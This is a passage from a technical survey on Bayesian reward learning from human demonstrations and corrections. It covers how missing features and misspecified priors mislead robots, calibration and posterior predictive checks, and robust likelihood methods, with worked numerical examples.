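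Asking people to attend to a feature changes their behaviour in a way the learner can interpret, which passive observation could not do. This approach still assumes that people attend to the feature when asked and then handle it as they really want, which the demonstrations can't confirm.

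## Wrong priors, missing features and tests of calibration

Asking people to attend to a neglected feature helps only if the robot's model includes that feature. For example, a person may push a robot arm away from their body when the robot's reward function accounts for the table and the laptop but not the distance to people. Every reward function the robot can consider is then wrong, and the posterior can only rank these incorrect functions against each other. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) made such cases detectable by estimating β together with the reward.

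### A low β as a warning

In this model, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and a person chooses a whole trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its total reward. The β that best explains a demonstrated trajectory is high if the trajectory scores well under some set of weights, and near zero if it scores badly under all of them. A β near zero makes every trajectory almost equally likely whatever the weights, so the demonstration barely changes the robot's beliefs about them. As in Bayesian REX, the weight vector has length 1, which keeps its scale separate from β.

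For example, a robot can carry a cup along three paths. One stays close to the table and scores 1 on a table feature. Another stays away from the laptop and scores 1 on a laptop feature. The third keeps the cup away from the person and happens to score 0.3 on the laptop feature. All other scores are zero. The robot considers two rewards, one for each feature, and a β of either 0 or 3. All four combinations start out equally probable. The table of results shows the robot's beliefs after the person has chosen the same path five times. In the last row, the third path scores 0.9 on the laptop feature instead of 0.3.

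| Path chosen | Laptop reward, β fixed at 3 | Laptop reward, β estimated | Probability that β is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide of the laptop | over 99.9% | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Away from the person (0.3) | 98.5% | 50.1% | 0.2% |
| Away from the person (0.9) | over 99.9% | 79.8% | 59.6% |

In the second row, a robot with a fixed β becomes almost certain that the person cares about the laptop, while a robot that estimates β learns nothing about the weights. In the last row, the warning fails because avoiding the person looks too much like avoiding the laptop. Five more choices would raise the probability of the laptop reward to 91%.

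### Tests with a robot arm

Twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward model used three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to a high β and the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, which none of the features captured, the posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

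With a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred the wrong reward from them. In a fourth test, people kept the cup close to the table, a feature the robot's model included. A single demonstration still gave an unclear answer, because the best trajectory under that feature drops to the table at once, while most people lowered the cup gradually. All 12 demonstrations together identified the right weights. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

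For physical corrections, the robot has to respond while the person is still pushing, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They compare the push *u* with *u*\*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}.$$

Here *k* is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has an excess of 10 − 9 = 1, while a push of 1 down and 3 sideways has an excess of 10 − 1 = 9. The second push's estimated β is therefore one-ninth as large, and the robot learns less from it. This version keeps a single estimate of the weights instead of a posterior.

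In a user study, 12 participants corrected the arm in four tasks, using both this method and one that learned from every push in full. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001), measured as the distance between the features of the robot's trajectory and those of the intended one. In the other two, regret was about the same (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with this method (p = 0.0046), but their answers on whether the robot did the task as they wanted did not differ significantly. This is unsurprising, since the method can discount a correction that the robot's features can't explain but can't supply the missing feature.

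The robot also needed calibration data from earlier pushes where the experimenters knew what each person was trying to correct. A more flexible reward function would make detection harder, because almost any single input could fit some wrong reward. The robot would then need many varied inputs to detect that no reward fits them all.

### What the prior decides

A missing feature amounts to a prior that gives the true reward zero probability. A prior that includes the true reward can also mislead, for example through its scale. Only the product of β and the rewards affects choices, so a prior on rewards is also a prior on how predictable the demonstrator is. With β fixed, a wide prior assumes a very reliable demonstrator, even if it was meant to be neutral. Suppose β is 1 and the difference in reward between two actions has a normal prior centred on zero. If the standard deviation is 10, the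 observer believes before seeing any data that there is an 83% chance that the demonstrator takes the better action more than nine times in ten. If the standard deviation is 1, that chance is 3%.

The prior matters most where there are no data. Let *r* be the reward for crossing a wet patch of floor. If the demonstrator could never have reached the patch, and *r* is independent of the other rewards in the prior, the posterior for *r* is the same as its prior, as it was for the lava in inverse reward design.

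If the demonstrator could have crossed the patch but walked around it all 20 times, *r* is probably well below the value of walking around, but the data don't establish how far below. Suppose walking around is worth 0 and β is 2. Under a normal prior with mean 0, the posterior mean of *r* is −1.8 if the prior's standard deviation is 1 and about −9 if it is 10. An apprentice in another building whose only way around a similar patch is a detour worth −5 will cross the patch under the first prior and take the detour under the second.

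A prior can also contain errors from earlier data. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that learns from demonstrations and then asks people to compare pairs of trajectories. The posterior from the demonstrations becomes the prior for the comparisons, so any errors about features the demonstrators neglected carry over. Suppose careless demonstrations leave the robot with an estimated weight of 0 on distance to people and a standard deviation of 0.1, when the true weight is 0.8. If β is 1 and the two trajectories differ by one unit in that feature, it takes at least 400 answers to provide as much information about the weight as the prior's standard deviation implies.

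Merker and colleagues therefore edit the prior before asking any questions. They keep the posterior for well-taught features, but use a flat distribution for neglected ones and one concentrated near zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant. To find the neglected features, they use the method from *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Features that people attend to vary little between demonstrations, so the method compares each feature's variance with its variance in simulated trajectories that do or don't optimise it. In simulation, the edited prior performed up to 30.8% better than the standard approach when there were few queries, and it also improved reward learning in a user study. The approach depends on classifying features correctly, though. If the language model wrongly labels a feature irrelevant, the edited prior will make its weight harder to learn.

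### Checking the computation

Simulation-based calibration extends the coverage check described in the introduction. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues designed it to find inaccurate computation and inconsistencies in a model's code (*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, 2018). The tester draws a true reward from the prior, simulates demonstrations, runs the inference and counts how many posterior samples fall below the true value. With nine independent samples, each count from 0 to 9 should come up 10% of the time over many runs. If the posterior were bell-shaped and the algorithm halved its standard deviation, counts of 0 and 9 would each come up about 24% of the time.

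An algorithm that ignores the demonstrations and returns the prior would pass both standard simulation-based calibration and the simpler coverage check that Bajgar and colleagues applied to AVRIL and QVIRL. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) show in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood, can detect this failure.

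Suppose two rewards are equally probable under the prior and there are enough demonstrations to tell them apart. An algorithm that samples from the prior instead of the posterior picks the wrong reward half the time. The true reward therefore has a higher likelihood than the sampled one in about half of the runs and a lower likelihood in almost none. With a correct posterior, these two outcomes would be equally common.

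A failed check shows that the simulator, the model's code and the inference algorithm don't all match, but not which of them is wrong. The check also takes a lot of computation, as the blog post *Simulation-based calibration* points out, because every run needs a new posterior. ValueWalk takes 2 to 19 hours per run in continuous control, so 100 runs would take between 8 and 79 days on one machine. QVIRL trains in 2 to 15 minutes, which would reduce the total to about a day or less.

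### Checking the model against people

Simulated demonstrators always follow the assumed model, so Modrák and colleagues recommend combining their method with checks on real data. One such check is the posterior predictive check, which compares the behaviour the posterior predicts with what people do, ideally using actions not used in the inference.

Suppose people in two rooms can walk through mud or around it, and the second room has twice as much mud. Out of habit, they walk through it 30% of the time in both rooms. A Boltzmann model with β fixed at 1 and a single weight for mud can't reproduce this, because any weight that makes people avoid mud makes them avoid it more often in the second room. With equal amounts of data from the two rooms, the best fit predicts 37% in the first and 26% in the second. With 500 held-out choices per room, the error in the first room is more than three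 standard errors, so the check detects a problem. With data from only one room, the model would fit the 30% perfectly and pass the check, even though the inferred weight might have nothing to do with what people want.

Neither kind of check can choose between rewards that predict the same behaviour. The two learners with different priors for the wet patch would each pass simulation-based calibration, because the simulated rewards would come from the learner's own prior. Their predictions are also similar. One gives a 4% chance that the demonstrator crosses next time and the other gives 0.2%, so 20 more detours would do little to distinguish them. If the demonstrator can't reach the patch, the predictions are identical. Only different evidence would help, such as a demonstration in which avoiding the patch carries a large penalty.

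### Repairing the likelihood

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf used a prior on β in 2011, and such priors have been tested in reward inference, including in Bobu and colleagues' experiments with people. The main drawback is that the robot may ignore someone whose wishes it can't represent. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification when β is low under every set of weights. If the robot estimates one β for a whole data set, a few very bad demonstrations can also make it discount all the good ones.

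Outlier models address this second problem. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) gives each action its own reliability α between 0 and 1, which plays the role of β. It defines α as exp(−γ²) and puts a Laplace prior on γ. The prior's sharp peak at zero makes most actions fully reliable, and its long tails let a few have almost no influence. The algorithm alternates between estimating the reliabilities and sampling rewards with PolicyWalk.

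Zheng and colleagues tested the method on gridworlds in which 10% of the trajectories were anomalous. It recovered the rewards and identified the anomalous trajectories more accurately than the 2007 method and a version with a Gaussian prior on γ. They then tested it on more than 3,000 taxi trajectories from Shenzhen, covering about 500 road segments. In the training data, 10% of the trips were by taxis without passengers or by drivers who were obviously taking detours. The method predicted held-out trips with passengers better than the other two methods, typically giving the drivers' actions a probability of about 96%.

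These tests assess the reward estimate and the predictions but not the width of a posterior, and the method returns only a mean reward. Zheng and colleagues also tuned its settings by hand. An outlier model can discard the most informative data. For example, it may treat a driver's rare detour to avoid a dangerous road as noise. It also doesn't protect against a bias that most of the actions share.

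Tempered posteriors come from general statistics. They raise the likelihood to a power η below 1:

$$P_\eta(R\mid D)\propto P(R)\,P(D\mid R)^\eta.$$

With η at 0.1, ten observations count as one. The person from the previous section takes the worse of two actions 60% of the time. After 50 choices, the true difference in reward is about five standard deviations from the centre of the ordinary posterior, and tempering reduces this to 1.8. After 5,000 choices, the distance is 15 standard deviations even with tempering. A constant η therefore only delays the false certainty. It also makes the intervals too wide when the model is right, and Bayes' rule does not determine what η should be.

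Generalised posteriors go further and replace the log-likelihood with another measure of fit. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) cites a 2016 framework by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker for updating beliefs this way. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, covered earlier, has a similar structure, but it was meant to learn distributions of rewards, not to correct for a wrong model of the demonstrator.

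The last repair, also standard in statistics, is to average over several models of the demonstrator, weighting each by its prior probability and by how well it predicts the data. In the 60% example, a Boltzmann model and a model in which the person undervalues the first action can explain the choices equally well, but they imply opposite preferences. If each model allows only the reward difference that fits the data, both keep their prior weights. The averaged posterior then has two peaks, which is more useful to a cautious planner than a single narrow peak in the wrong place.

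Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a related idea to reward inference by estimating the expert's reward together with the expert's beliefs about how the environment works, using a prior on how accurate those beliefs are. Their algorithms outperformed other methods in simulated robot control, and the learned policy was robust when the prior assumed a highly accurate expert. This covers one kind of mistake, wrong beliefs about the environment. Every other kind needs its own model and planning calculations, and if none of the models is right, more data will still concentrate the average's weight on whichever predicts best.
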